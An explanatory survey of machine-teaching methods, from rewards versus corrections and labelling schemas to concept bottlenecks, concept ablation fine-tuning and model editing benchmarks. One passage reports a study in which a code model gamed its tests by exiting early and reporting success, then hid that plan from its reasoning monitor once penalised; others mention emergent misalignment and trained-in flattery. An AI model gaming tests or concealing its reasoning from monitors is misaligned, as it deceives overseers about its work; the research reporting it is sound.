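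COACH learned all five behaviours in the study, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget earlier lessons, and in one case praise caused the forgetting. The trainer had used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and had then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it one reward, it drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as a lower rating than the earlier burst, so its estimate for staying fell below its estimate for moving.

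One of the paper's co-authors did all the training, so the robot trials don't show how well other people could train a robot with COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the algorithm to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft, but *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the test tasks as simplistic toy problems.

These results suggest that corrections stay valid as the learner improves, an advantage separate from how much information they carry. "The right action here is to turn left" remains true however well the learner was doing when the teacher said it, so a system can store the correction and train on it again. Praise for a slow but safe route may mislead the learner a week later, when it has found a better one.

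### Where reward is the better choice

The calculation for 1,000 answers assumes that the teacher can supply the right one, but often she can't. She may recognise a good joke or a clear explanation without being able to write one. In such cases a reward may be all she can give.

A single correction also gives only one answer, even when many would do. If a customer's question has twenty good replies, training on the teacher's reply favours it over the other nineteen, whereas a judge can reward any of the twenty.

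Reward can also take a learner beyond its teacher's skill. DAgger's guarantee compares the learner with the expert, and training on the expert's answers does not directly reward the learner for doing better. A learner rewarded for its lap time in a race can keep improving after it becomes faster than the expert. Microsoft notes that reinforcement learning with neural networks has beaten people at video games.

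Training a model on its own answers may also disturb its other abilities less than training on corrections. The policy gradient raises the probability of some answers the model already gives. A correction may be a text the model would almost never have produced, and fitting that text can require larger changes to its weights. This is at most a tendency, since a long run of reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal, and a correction can be a small edit of the model's own answer.

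The main danger of reward is that a learner can earn it without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a language model trained on programming tasks and rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. The model found that it could make the program stop early and report success before all the tests had run. When the researchers also penalised it for reasoning openly about such tricks, after heavy training it still cheated but no longer revealed the plan in its written reasoning.

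If a programmer had supplied working code for those tasks, the model would have gained nothing by stopping the program early, because training would have compared its code with hers. But corrections protect against this kind of gaming only for the answers they cover, and someone has to write them. Using human judges doesn't fully prevent gaming either, because a model can also win their approval through mistakes they can't see.

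### Lessons combined with rewards

Bonsai's method for industrial control systems combined an engineer's lesson plan with rewards. Microsoft gives the example of a factory machine that drifts out of adjustment as the temperature and humidity change. An engineer would write the plan in a programming language called Inkling, specifying what matters for the task and how to tell whether the system is doing well. The learner would then try different adjustments in a simulator and receive rewards or penalties based on how quickly and precisely it calibrated the machine.

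Mark Hammond, Bonsai's founder, argued that a learner without such guidance explores at random and often never finds a solution. The company compares its method to teaching a child baseball by starting with the ball on a stand, then throwing it gently, and only later fast.

The gradient calculation shows why lessons of this kind could help. Suppose a task needs two skills, the learner has a 10% chance of getting each one right, and it earns a reward only when it gets both right. Its chance of success is 1%, so the expected update is a hundred times smaller than with a correction. If the engineer splits the task and rewards each skill separately, the expected update for each is only ten times smaller. She never has to demonstrate the right adjustment, and the learner may find a better one than she would have chosen. Microsoft's account doesn't include a measured comparison with reinforcement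 learning alone, so it is better evidence for the idea than for the size of the benefit.

### Written feedback for language models

A language model can read a reason in ordinary words, so a teacher doesn't have to turn it into a feature first. Researchers have tested whether such feedback teaches a model more than a score does.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained models on programming, science questions and software tool use. A failed program usually produces an error message as well as a failing score. Their method shows the model its attempt together with that message and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each word of the attempt. It then trains the model to give those probabilities without seeing the message. The model therefore gets a separate signal for each word instead of a single score for the whole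 attempt, which eases the credit assignment problem. On the same tasks, the method reached higher accuracy than reinforcement learning from scores alone and needed fewer attempts.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's instructions and leaves its weights alone. A language model reads records of earlier attempts, including any error messages and comments from the evaluation, and rewrites the instructions to avoid the same mistakes. Results were up to 20% better than with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts, though the average gain was smaller.

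Most of the feedback in these experiments came from software, which produces error messages with no extra work. A person could score several answers in the time it takes to explain what is wrong with one, and neither comparison counts that extra time. The methods also depend on the model understanding the feedback well enough to improve its answer. If it can't use an explanation it has been given, training it to answer as though it had read one will not help.

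## Shaping a concept on purpose

In Simard's car park example, the pupil judges cars by the second digit of the licence plate, and this rule fits every label. More labelled cars would probably rule it out, but many other rules that the teacher did not mean would still fit the labels.

### How many rules the examples leave open

Suppose each car has five yes-or-no attributes: whether it is cheap, did well in crash tests, uses little fuel, is electric, and has an even second digit on its plate. That makes 2⁵ = 32 kinds of car. A rule classifies each kind as "good" or "bad", so there are 2³² possible rules, more than four billion. Each label on a new kind of car halves the number of rules that fit all the labels so far. After 20 different kinds have been labeled, 12 remain unlabeled, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules still fit. Half of these rules classify any given unlabeled kind as "good" and half as "bad",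 so the labels alone give no reason to prefer either answer.

The learner still produces an answer because its algorithm favours some rules over others. Many algorithms favour simple rules, which often helps, but it doesn't help to choose between "the second digit is even" and "it did well in crash tests", because they are equally simple.

If the teacher says that only crash tests and fuel consumption matter, there are four kinds of car to tell apart and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Four labels, one for each kind, are enough to identify the right one. Naming the attributes is important, because if she said only that no more than two of the five matter, 112 rules would remain: two that ignore every attribute, ten that use one and a hundred that use two. Identifying the right rule could then take seven labels or more, even with well-chosen cars.

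Her advice can also be wrong. Suppose she rejects expensive cars too but forgets to mention price. Her four labels won't reveal the omission, because whatever four answers she gives, one of the 16 rules will fit them. She should therefore label more than four cars, since she will see a training error only if she gives different answers to two cars with the same crash-test and fuel values.

People also need help thinking of the right attributes. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes an experiment at Microsoft Research in which people used a tool called Feature Insight to invent features by comparing examples. They produced better classifiers when the tool gave them visual summaries than when they looked at the raw data. Comparing sets of examples instead of individual ones helped only when people also had the summaries.

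### Data that accumulates and knowledge with a purpose

Simard distinguishes knowledge that a person creates on purpose from data that accumulates. A website's records of whether each visitor clicked on an advertisement can train a click-prediction model, although nobody chose those records for what they would teach. A teacher who labels a page or lists ingredients chooses it to convey something. In his interview with Microsoft Research, Simard called such labels intentional, and costly because they come from a human.

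That effort is one reason to reuse them. Someone who has taught a model to recognise botanical gardens for a gardening classifier could share it with a colleague who is building a tourism classifier. The colleague would then depend on that model, so she would need to know which version she has and how to restore the old one if a change breaks her classifier. Simard would therefore save the labels, features and schemas together as one version, as programmers do with source code, because a team that restored only some of them could not rebuild the model. He sees no need to do this for data that a system collects automatically.

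Simard and colleagues group related models into one "solution" and retrain them together, since each can affect the others. A model imported from another solution is a fixed package that changes only when the teacher updates it. The teacher keeps all her old labels because, they argue, labels always retain some meaning. Rebuilding a model exactly also requires its features and training to give the same result every time.

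The division is less clear than Simard suggests. If a model learns from clicks as well as from a teacher's labels, nobody can rebuild it exactly once the clicks are gone. Following his advice would recover what the teacher contributed, but might not recover what the model learned from the clicks.

### Changing one relation and no labels

A schema lets a teacher state a relation between concepts once instead of repeating it in many labels. Suppose she specifies that tennis is a sport and that no article is about both tennis and soccer. When she labels an article "tennis", the system can then add "sport" and "not soccer" by itself. If a relation has exceptions, some of the added labels will be wrong. For example, an article comparing the pay of tennis and soccer players would be labeled "not soccer". A schema can also specify the order in which things appear in a text, such as the zip code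 coming after the state in an American address.

The main example in the 2017 position paper is the gardening classifier, whose teacher first counts pages about botanical gardens as gardening and later decides that they don't belong. Say she has labelled 600 pages, 45 of them about botanical gardens. If she has only the labels "gardening" and "not gardening", she has to find those 45 pages and change each one. If she has taught home gardening and botanical gardens as separate concepts, her schema contains the line

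gardening = home gardening or botanical garden

which she replaces with

gardening = home gardening and not botanical garden

The edit changes no labels. It takes as long for 45,000 pages as for 45, and she can undo it later. Anyone who takes over the classifier can also read what she decided. Simard and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the sub-concepts here benefits only the teacher, not the learning algorithm.

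With the new line, she has to decide how to treat pages that fit both descriptions, such as a botanical garden's advice on pruning roses. The line rejects them, whereas the simpler "gardening = home gardening" would accept them. If she had labeled each page separately, she might have treated such pages differently from one day to the next without noticing.

Even with decomposition, a teacher who never separated botanical gardens has to go through the pages once before she can use the relation. Errors in the sub-concepts also carry over. If the botanical-garden model misses one page in ten, the new line will still let some of the missed pages through as gardening.

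But separate models make such errors easier to trace. When a team retrains one large model on extra examples, the model may get some pages wrong that it used to get right, even if its overall accuracy holds steady. The team then has to test the whole model again. A teacher with a separate botanical-garden model can test that part alone. Simard and colleagues warn that finding a good decomposition takes practice, and that the same concept can have several. They compare decomposition to Socrates' way of teaching, in which a good question gives the pupil a sub-concept that makes the main question easier.

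### How much a teacher's own concept moves

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014), Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in what a person means by a category while labeling. To find out how common it is, they had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. According to Amershi, the experts gave 81.7% of pages the same label both times, an average of about 37 changed labels per expert.

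Carelessness could also cause changes, but about as many should go from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". A person who has become stricter changes labels mostly in one direction. The researchers therefore used a test of symmetry to check for an imbalance between the two directions, and found a significant one for six of the nine experts. With two possible labels and 37 changes, a split of 25 to 12 would be just enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain six such results, though the test can't show why the experts' standards changed.

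Kulesza and colleagues then built a tool for structured labelling, which lets people postpone the decision. Someone sorting pages about cats can make groups within "cat" and "not cat", name them (for example, "lions" or "cat posters"), and later move a whole group across or merge it with another. A second version also suggests a group for each new page and shows similar pages. In a controlled lab study, people using structured labelling revised their labels significantly more often than people using ordinary labelling, and their labels were more consistent. They also preferred structured labelling. The extra revisions are a good sign, because people who can see their earlier decisions can change them to match their later ones.

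Other kinds of labelling have the same problem. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018) describes analysts, such as social scientists sorting social media messages, who start with a loose idea of their categories and refine it as they read. *Consistency is Key* (2025) found that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. That figure includes contradictions caused by slips and ambiguous texts as well as changes of mind, so it is an upper limit on concept evolution in those tasks.

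When a team hires labellers, it has to define the concept before anyone has seen much data. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that writing complete guidelines is often too much work, even for concepts that seem simple, and that gaps in the guidelines lead honest workers to different answers. Their system uses disagreements among workers to find and group the unclear cases, so that the owner of the problem can decide how to label each group afterwards.

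Concept evolution also makes training errors harder to diagnose. Two conflicting labels may each have matched the teacher's concept when she gave them. If she mistakes the conflict for feature blindness and adds a feature, the learner will learn a mixture of her old and new concepts.

### Named concepts inside a neural network

Simard's teacher assembles her concept from separate models. A concept bottleneck model does something similar within one neural network. Its first part predicts concepts that people have named, and its second part works out the final answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this design to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. One of their ways of training both parts together minimises

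(error in the final answer) + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

where a larger λ makes the network pay more attention to predicting the concepts correctly.

The design lets a person correct the findings behind an answer as well as the answer itself. If the network misses a bone spur, a radiologist can change that prediction, and the second part recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with the true values for just two findings, the typical error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Such a correction applies to one X-ray and doesn't change the network's weights. It helps with later patients only if someone adds the corrected finding to the training data and retrains the network.

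Somebody also has to label the concepts in the training examples, here ten findings for each knee. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) object that such labels often don't exist and aren't easy to get from users. They add that people can't read how these models define a concept. For tables with very many columns, they ask people to label which features belong to a concept rather than label individual cases. With hospital records, a doctor might say that an insulin prescription belongs to "diabetes" and a flu vaccination does not, instead of judging thousands of patients one by one. This is similar to the word lists that teachers wrote in ICE.

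### Whether the network's concept is the human one

A network can predict "bone spur" correctly in most cases and still use something other than bone spurs to do it. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* with methods that estimate which parts of an image influence each prediction. They found that the predicted concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. These methods are imperfect, but the bird data suggest how such a mismatch could arise. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network can use a shortcut to predict the concepts instead of the final answer. For example, it can recognise the species from the wings and predict the beak's attributes correctly without using the part of the image that shows the beak.

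The second part of the network can also use the concept predictions in ways the teacher did not intend. A concept prediction is usually a probability, and small differences between probabilities can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a model that had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". On images of the other eight digits, both concepts are always false, so they should be useless for the task. The model still did clearly better than guessing because, for example, a 9 and a 0 get slightly different probabilities of being a 4.

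Researchers call this leakage. Designers can reduce it by passing on only "yes" or "no" for each concept, though this usually makes the model less accurate. Correcting a leaking concept may have a surprising result, because the number the teacher replaces carried more information than the concept's name suggests. She can test a concept by collecting examples in which features that usually occur together do not, such as a bird with a familiar wing and an unusual beak, and checking whether the prediction matches the beak.

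### Penalising the wrong reasons

A teacher can also leave the network's design alone and tell it what to ignore. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For each training example, she marks the parts of the input that should not affect the answer, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. Training then minimises

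Σₙ −log pₙ(right answer) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × g_nd)² + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The first term is the ordinary loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if the teacher marked part d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g_nd is the rate at which the network's output changes with that part of the input. The program calculates g_nd by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the possible answers and taking the derivative with respect to that part. The third term is the usual penalty on large weights.

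Suppose a very small network with two answers, "good" and "bad", assigns a probability of 0.9 to "good" for a good car, and gives the licence-plate digit a weight of 3. The derivative is then 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −2.4, and its square is 5.76. The ordinary loss on this car is −log(0.9), or about 0.11. With λ₁ set to 1, the penalty is more than fifty times the ordinary loss, so training will shrink the digit's weight and make the network rely on the crash tests instead.

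Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. In training, the shade of the square identified the digit, and in testing it was random. An ordinary network got nearly all the training images right but only about 55% of the test images. Penalising the network for relying on the squares restored almost all of the lost test accuracy.

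They also suggested a method for when nobody knows in advance what to mark. The program trains one network, then trains a second with a penalty for relying on the same parts of the input, and so on. Each network fits the training examples for a different reason, and a person who understands the subject picks the one whose reason makes sense. In the car park example, the teacher would choose between the licence-plate rule and the crash-test rule.

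The method works best when the right and wrong reasons are in different parts of the input. If a network recognises polar bears by their colour when it should use their shape, colour and shape are in the same pixels, and marking those pixels would remove the bear as well. The derivative also measures only the effect of small changes, so a network might ignore a slightly different shade of grey and still react to a very different one.

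### Choosing what fine-tuning teaches

Large language models represent many concepts as directions among their activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can strengthen a concept the teacher didn't mean to teach. In one case, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training examples were consistent with both a lesson about code and a lesson about behaving badly in general.

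Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove the unwanted concept while the model learns. They first look for directions that may matter in the fine-tuning, and examine the texts that activate each one to work out what it represents. They then choose the directions for concepts they don't want. During fine-tuning, the program removes the part of each activation that lies along such a direction:

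h′ = h − (h · v)v

where h is the activation and v is the unwanted direction, with length 1. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The model cannot use the missing component to fit the examples, so it has to fit them in some other way. After training, it runs normally with nothing removed.

This reduced harmful answers in the insecure-code case about tenfold without any change to the training examples, and the models did no worse on the task they were being taught. The method also helped on multiple-choice tasks where a misleading cue had agreed with the right answer throughout training, another form of the licence-plate problem. It depends on finding a direction for the unwanted concept and interpreting it correctly. If a direction carries two concepts at once, removing it also takes away the one the teacher wanted.

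*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does almost the reverse. To find a direction for a trait such as flattery, the researchers subtract the model's average activations on answers without the trait from its average activations on answers with it. They then add this direction to the activations during fine-tuning. Because the added direction already makes the model more flattering, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights as much to match flattering training examples. When the researchers stop adding the direction after training, the model flatters less than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. In their tests, this limited the unwanted change with little damage to the model's general abilities.

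The methods in this section require different degrees of access to the model:

| Method | What the teacher supplies | Access to the model's interior |
|---|---|---|
| Structured labelling | Labels in named groups | None |
| Schemas and decomposition | Relations, and labels for sub-concepts | None, since each part can be a black box |
| Concept bottleneck | Labels for named concepts, and corrections to them | Needed to build the network, and to change a concept in use |
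| Penalty on wrong reasons | Marks on irrelevant parts of the input | Needed during training |
| Removing or adding a direction | A choice of unwanted concept | Needed before and during training |

The teacher of a black-box model can't use the last three, but if she can submit examples for retraining, she can still add cases that separate the two rules. CoAlign works this way, using a language model to help people find such cases.

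### The objection from scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against structure supplied by hand in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems for chess, Go, speech and vision, saw early gains, and then lost to general methods that used more computation. On this view, a teacher's features and sub-concepts help only until somebody trains a larger model.

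Simard shares part of the criticism. He blames the failure of 1980s expert systems on their giant collections of rules, which nobody could break down into simple problems. He considers deep learning far more successful but thinks it also lacks decomposition, so he wanted a middle way between the two. In the position paper, Simard and colleagues expect large models to have trouble where labelled data is scarce, as with misspellings specific to one field or rare situations on the road. They propose combining such models with teaching.

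Some of Simard's predictions about scale have held up poorly. In 2019 he argued that nobody could teach a machine to write a book from pairs of scenarios and finished books, even with buildings full of them, because too many wrong functions would fit the pairs. People can write books, he said, because they first learn about sentences, chapters, metaphor and character. Language models now write long stories, and they learned such intermediate skills in training without anyone listing them or teaching them one at a time. However, they learned by predicting every next word in a huge body of text, which gives a learner far more information than scenario-and-book pairs alone.

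The same development weakens the case for writing features by hand when there are few labels. A language model trained on millions of recipes may need only a handful of labels, or a short description, to recognise another. Even the ICE models did better with common words and phrases than with their teachers' lists. Sutton's argument is stronger if the aim is accuracy on a concept that most people would define the same way.

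Scale doesn't help in the same way with the gardening teacher's problem. Whether a botanical garden counts as gardening depends on what she wants the classifier for, and a larger model has no more information about that than a smaller one. It can learn how most people use the word, but she may use it differently. In concept ablation, a middle way that Simard did not describe, the large model supplies the concepts and a person decides which of them the fine-tuning may use.

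The teacher may not need any special method for this. She can write "botanical gardens don't count as gardening" in her instructions to a language model, which serves the same purpose as the line in her schema. But software applies a schema the same way to every page, while a language model may follow the sentence on one page and overlook it on the next, so she still has to check its answers.

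## Correcting a large neural model one error at a time

Suppose the gardening teacher has written "botanical gardens don't count as gardening" in her instructions, and the language model accepts a page about a botanical garden anyway. The recipe teacher could use training errors to tell whether a label was wrong or a feature was missing, but this mostly fails with a pretrained language model. The model has billions of weights and forms its own features, so with enough training it can fit almost any single correction, including a wrong one. The teacher then sees no training error, whether the model has learned her concept or only memorised the page.

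A language model also uses the same weights to produce answers about gardening, tax law and French grammar, so a change that repairs one answer can alter the others. In the recipe classifier, the weight for measurement words affected only pages that contained such words. The teacher can explain an error to a language model in an ordinary sentence, but she has little control over how widely the model will apply the correction.

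### Three measures of a correction

Model editing means changing particular facts or behaviours in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers in this field usually judge a correction by three measures. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give an example in which a model doesn't know who the photographer Grete Stern married:

| Measure | What it tests | Test question after the correction |
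|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the error is fixed | "To whom was Grete Stern married?" should get the answer "Horacio Coppola" |
| Generalisation | Whether related cases are fixed | "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" should get the same answer |
| Locality | Whether unrelated behaviour stays the same | "When was the clock tower built in London?" should get the answer it got before |

All three measures are needed because a failed edit can score perfectly on one or two of them. A model that ignores the correction has perfect locality, and one that answers "Horacio Coppola" to everything has perfect reliability and generalisation.

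Some researchers also test portability, which is whether the model can reason with the new fact, for example to work out where Stern's husband was born. Others check general abilities such as mathematics, since a few unrelated questions may not reveal wider damage.

### Four places to put a correction

Fine-tuning is closest to the retraining in ordinary machine teaching. The teacher supplies a question x and the right answer y, and training changes the weights to make y more probable after x. Training can change every weight, although people often train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. Each correction requires a short training run and a check of what else has changed.

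The training examples can include the teacher's explanation. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes examples that contain the input, a critique of the model's first answer, and the revised answer. Early studies left out the critique, but later ones kept it so that the model could learn how a criticism leads to a change. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to produce answers that fit a given written comment, without first converting the comment into a score.

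A direct edit changes selected weights. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, describe one well-known editor, ROME, as writing a new pair of key and value into one layer of the model. In a simplified version, the key k is the list of numbers that represents "Grete Stern" at that layer, and the layer multiplies it by a table of weights W. The result, Wk, leads to the wrong husband. If v is the result that would lead to the right one, the new weights are

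W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

With these weights, the key k produces exactly v. For any other input q, the result shifts by (k · q)/(k · k) times the full correction. A rephrased question with a ratio of 0.9 gets 90% of the correction, and an unrelated one with a ratio of 0.05 gets 5%. How far the correction spreads therefore depends on which inputs the model represents similarly, which the teacher usually doesn't know. ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce the effect on other inputs. The edit is quick, but it requires access to the weights and a good choice of layer.

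The third option is to store corrections in a memory that the system reads when it runs. GRACE keeps the original weights and adds a store of keys and corrections. When an input is close enough to a stored key, the matching correction replaces part of the model's internal calculation. WISE keeps edited knowledge in a side memory, and a router selects either the side memory or the main memory for each question. Such a system can miss a question that needs a correction or apply the correction to one that doesn't.

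Storing corrections also takes memory. *LadderEdit* (2026) treats the amount of detail kept for each correction as the bottleneck once a model has thousands of them. In its experiments, storing rough versions of many corrections worked much better than using the same memory for exact versions of fewer.

The last option is to write a rule in the prompt, as the gardening teacher did. This changes no weights, takes seconds and is easy to undo. But the model has to process the rule with every request. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLVF* that a long list of rules means each answer requires more computation, and makes it harder to tell which rules apply to a given request.

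| Place | What goes in | What changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A question and its right answer, sometimes with a critique | Any of the weights, or a small added set | A training run, and possible damage elsewhere |
| Direct edit | A fact and its new value | Selected weights in a few layers | Access to the weights, and damage that builds up |
| Stored memory | A correction and a key that shows when it applies | The memory, while the original weights can stay the same | Storage, searching, and wrong or missed matches |
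| Rule in the prompt | A sentence | Only the text the model reads | Extra text in every request, and rules applied too widely or overlooked |

The teacher of a black-box model can write rules in its prompt. She can also keep a memory outside the model, such as a file of written corrections, and have a program select the relevant ones for each request. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Without access to the model's interior, she can't edit it directly or use memories like GRACE that act inside it.

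### Why edits seemed to work almost every time

Before 2025, papers on model editing often reported success rates near 100%. Yang and colleagues found that the usual tests had made the task too easy. One problem was teacher forcing, in which the test program supplies the earlier words of the right answer while the model predicts the later ones. If the model is asked to name someone's husband and the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", it is given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. The program also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hid any later errors, such as naming a second husband.

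Yang and colleagues collected questions that models had answered wrongly, corrected the errors one at a time, and let the corrected model write its answer without help. Another language model judged the answers. On one version of Llama 2, six editing methods fixed an average of 38.5% of the errors, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Fine-tuning fixed 61%, ROME 59% and WISE 22%.

GRACE fell from 98% in the usual test to 1%, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then added false information. It was also sensitive to the wording of the request. On Llama 3, putting instructions before the question cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with the lenient scoring. Perhaps the extra text moved the question too far from its stored key.

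To check a correction, a teacher should therefore ask the question as a user would, with the usual instructions included, and read the whole reply.

### Thousands of corrections to one model

Each of those edits started from a fresh copy of the model. People keep finding errors in a deployed model, so its teacher will want to keep the earlier corrections when adding a new one. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits to the same model in sequence, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

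The simplified edit above shows how this could happen. Suppose each edit shifts the model's output on an unrelated input by 5% of a full correction, in a random direction. One edit may do no visible harm, but the shifts from 1,000 edits add up to about √1,000 × 5%, or 1.6 full corrections. If the shifts all go in the same direction, the total is 50 full corrections. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) distinguishes catastrophic forgetting, in which new edits disturb earlier ones, from model collapse, in which the weights drift so far that the model loses its general abilities too.

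Jung and colleagues compared seven methods after a long run of corrections, using a set of about 3,000 cases. They applied the edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one by one and tested it only after the last. These are the scores, from 0 to 1, when the model wrote its own answers:

| Method | Where the correction goes | Error fixed | Rephrased question fixed | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
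| FT-L | Fine-tuning of a few layers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| R-ROME | Direct edit | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| MEMIT | Direct edit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | Stored memory | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| WISE | Stored memory | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| AlphaEdit | Direct edit | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| GLIME | Constrained fine-tuning of a few layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

GRACE preserved the most unrelated answers but fixed almost none of the errors. FT-L, R-ROME and MEMIT ruined the model. Jung and colleagues' method, GLIME, fixed the most errors and scored nearly as high on rephrased questions. But it scored only 0.38 on preserving unrelated answers, so much of the model's other behaviour still changed. The edited model also answered only 18% of the questions that required combining a new fact with others, so a model can often state a corrected fact but not reason with it.

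GLIME trains simultaneously on the new correction, a small sample of earlier corrections, and a set of general conversations in which one reply is better than another. Repeating earlier corrections helps the model retain them, and the conversations discourage it from damaging its ordinary writing to fit a single fact. GLIME also removes the part of each weight update that lies along directions important to earlier corrections. Concept ablation uses the same kind of subtraction on activations. The tests covered two models with seven or eight billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently.

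Other recent editors deal with the same conflict between learning and preservation. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) argues that a long sequence of edits can't succeed if the editor has to fit every new fact exactly or leave everything else exactly as it was. It treats the sequence as a least-squares problem, which allows small errors in both. *More Edits, More Stable* studies lifelong normalization, a technique with which early edits can make later ones more stable. If this holds widely, whether a long series of corrections damages a model depends on the editor. *LadderEdit* warns that as edits accumulate, a method may still protect unrelated knowledge while new corrections work only for the exact question the teacher used.

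### Feedback that reaches too far

Factual edits often fail to spread to related questions, but written feedback about behaviour can spread too far. Stephan and colleagues give the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model given this feedback may also drop emojis from messages to friends.

They tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and sorted requests by whether the feedback applied. Suppose a user asks for only code in reply to specific Python coding questions. That feedback applies to a request for a queue in Python, but not to a question about the Haitian revolution or about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The last question is a near miss, the kind of negative example that Cakmak and Thomaz told their teachers to choose.

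In the results below, the second column shows how much the model followed the feedback where it applied, and the third shows how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same.

| Method | Change where the feedback applies | Change where it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
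| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, with examples of unchanged behaviour | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the rule in the prompt had the strongest effect, but much of that effect was on requests the rule wasn't meant for, even though the prompt told the model to apply the feedback selectively. Asking the model to think first about whether the rule applied reduced these errors, but it also made the model miss more of the requests the rule was meant for.

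Stephan and colleagues' method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a small training set. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies and similar requests to which it doesn't. The model answers the first group, revises its answers to follow the feedback, and trains to prefer the revisions. It also trains on its original answers to the second group and to a sample of unrelated requests, so that its behavior there stays the same. Because GPT-4 determines where the feedback applies, the training set will repeat any misinterpretation hundreds of times.

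Two corrections could also be combined with little computation. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each piece of feedback and added the adapters' weights together in pairs. Across ten pairs, the model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as before, with no extra change to its other behavior. The experiment combined only two adapters at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen with hundreds. Models have become much better at following instructions since 2024, so a rule in the prompt may now overreach by a quite different amount.

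### CoAlign

C3PO has a language model decide where a correction applies. *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) describes a way for a person to decide instead. Its system, CoAlign, uses a global model and a local model. People will use the global model, which has to handle the original task and every concept anyone has added. The local model is a small model of a single concept and takes little compute.

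Suppose a teacher wants a sentiment classifier to learn that a person's religion is neither positive nor negative. She starts with a few labelled sentences, such as "I'm Muslim", which should be neutral. CoAlign then repeats these steps:

1. It trains the local model on her sentences, and the global model on those sentences together with the older data.
2. It gives GPT-3 some of her sentences and has it write similar ones, favouring sentences on which the two models disagree.
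3. The teacher rejects any new sentence that has nothing to do with her concept and labels the rest.
4. It retrains both models and looks for new disagreements.

Like the MATE teachers who compared two models, she finds errors by looking at where the models disagree, and each label she gives improves one or both of them. She is finished when the system can't find any more disagreements. CoAlign also shows her some sentences on which the models agree, because both may have learned the same mistake.

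An example from the paper shows how a disagreement can expose a shortcut. A model adds up three weighted features and always chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. Within the teacher's concept, features 1 and 2 always have the same value. She gives one example with features 1 and 2 but not feature 3, and labels it 2. The local model learns the weights (1, 1, 0). The global model must also fit an older example, which has features 2 and 3 but not feature 1 and is also labeled 2. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (2/3, 4/3, 2/3).

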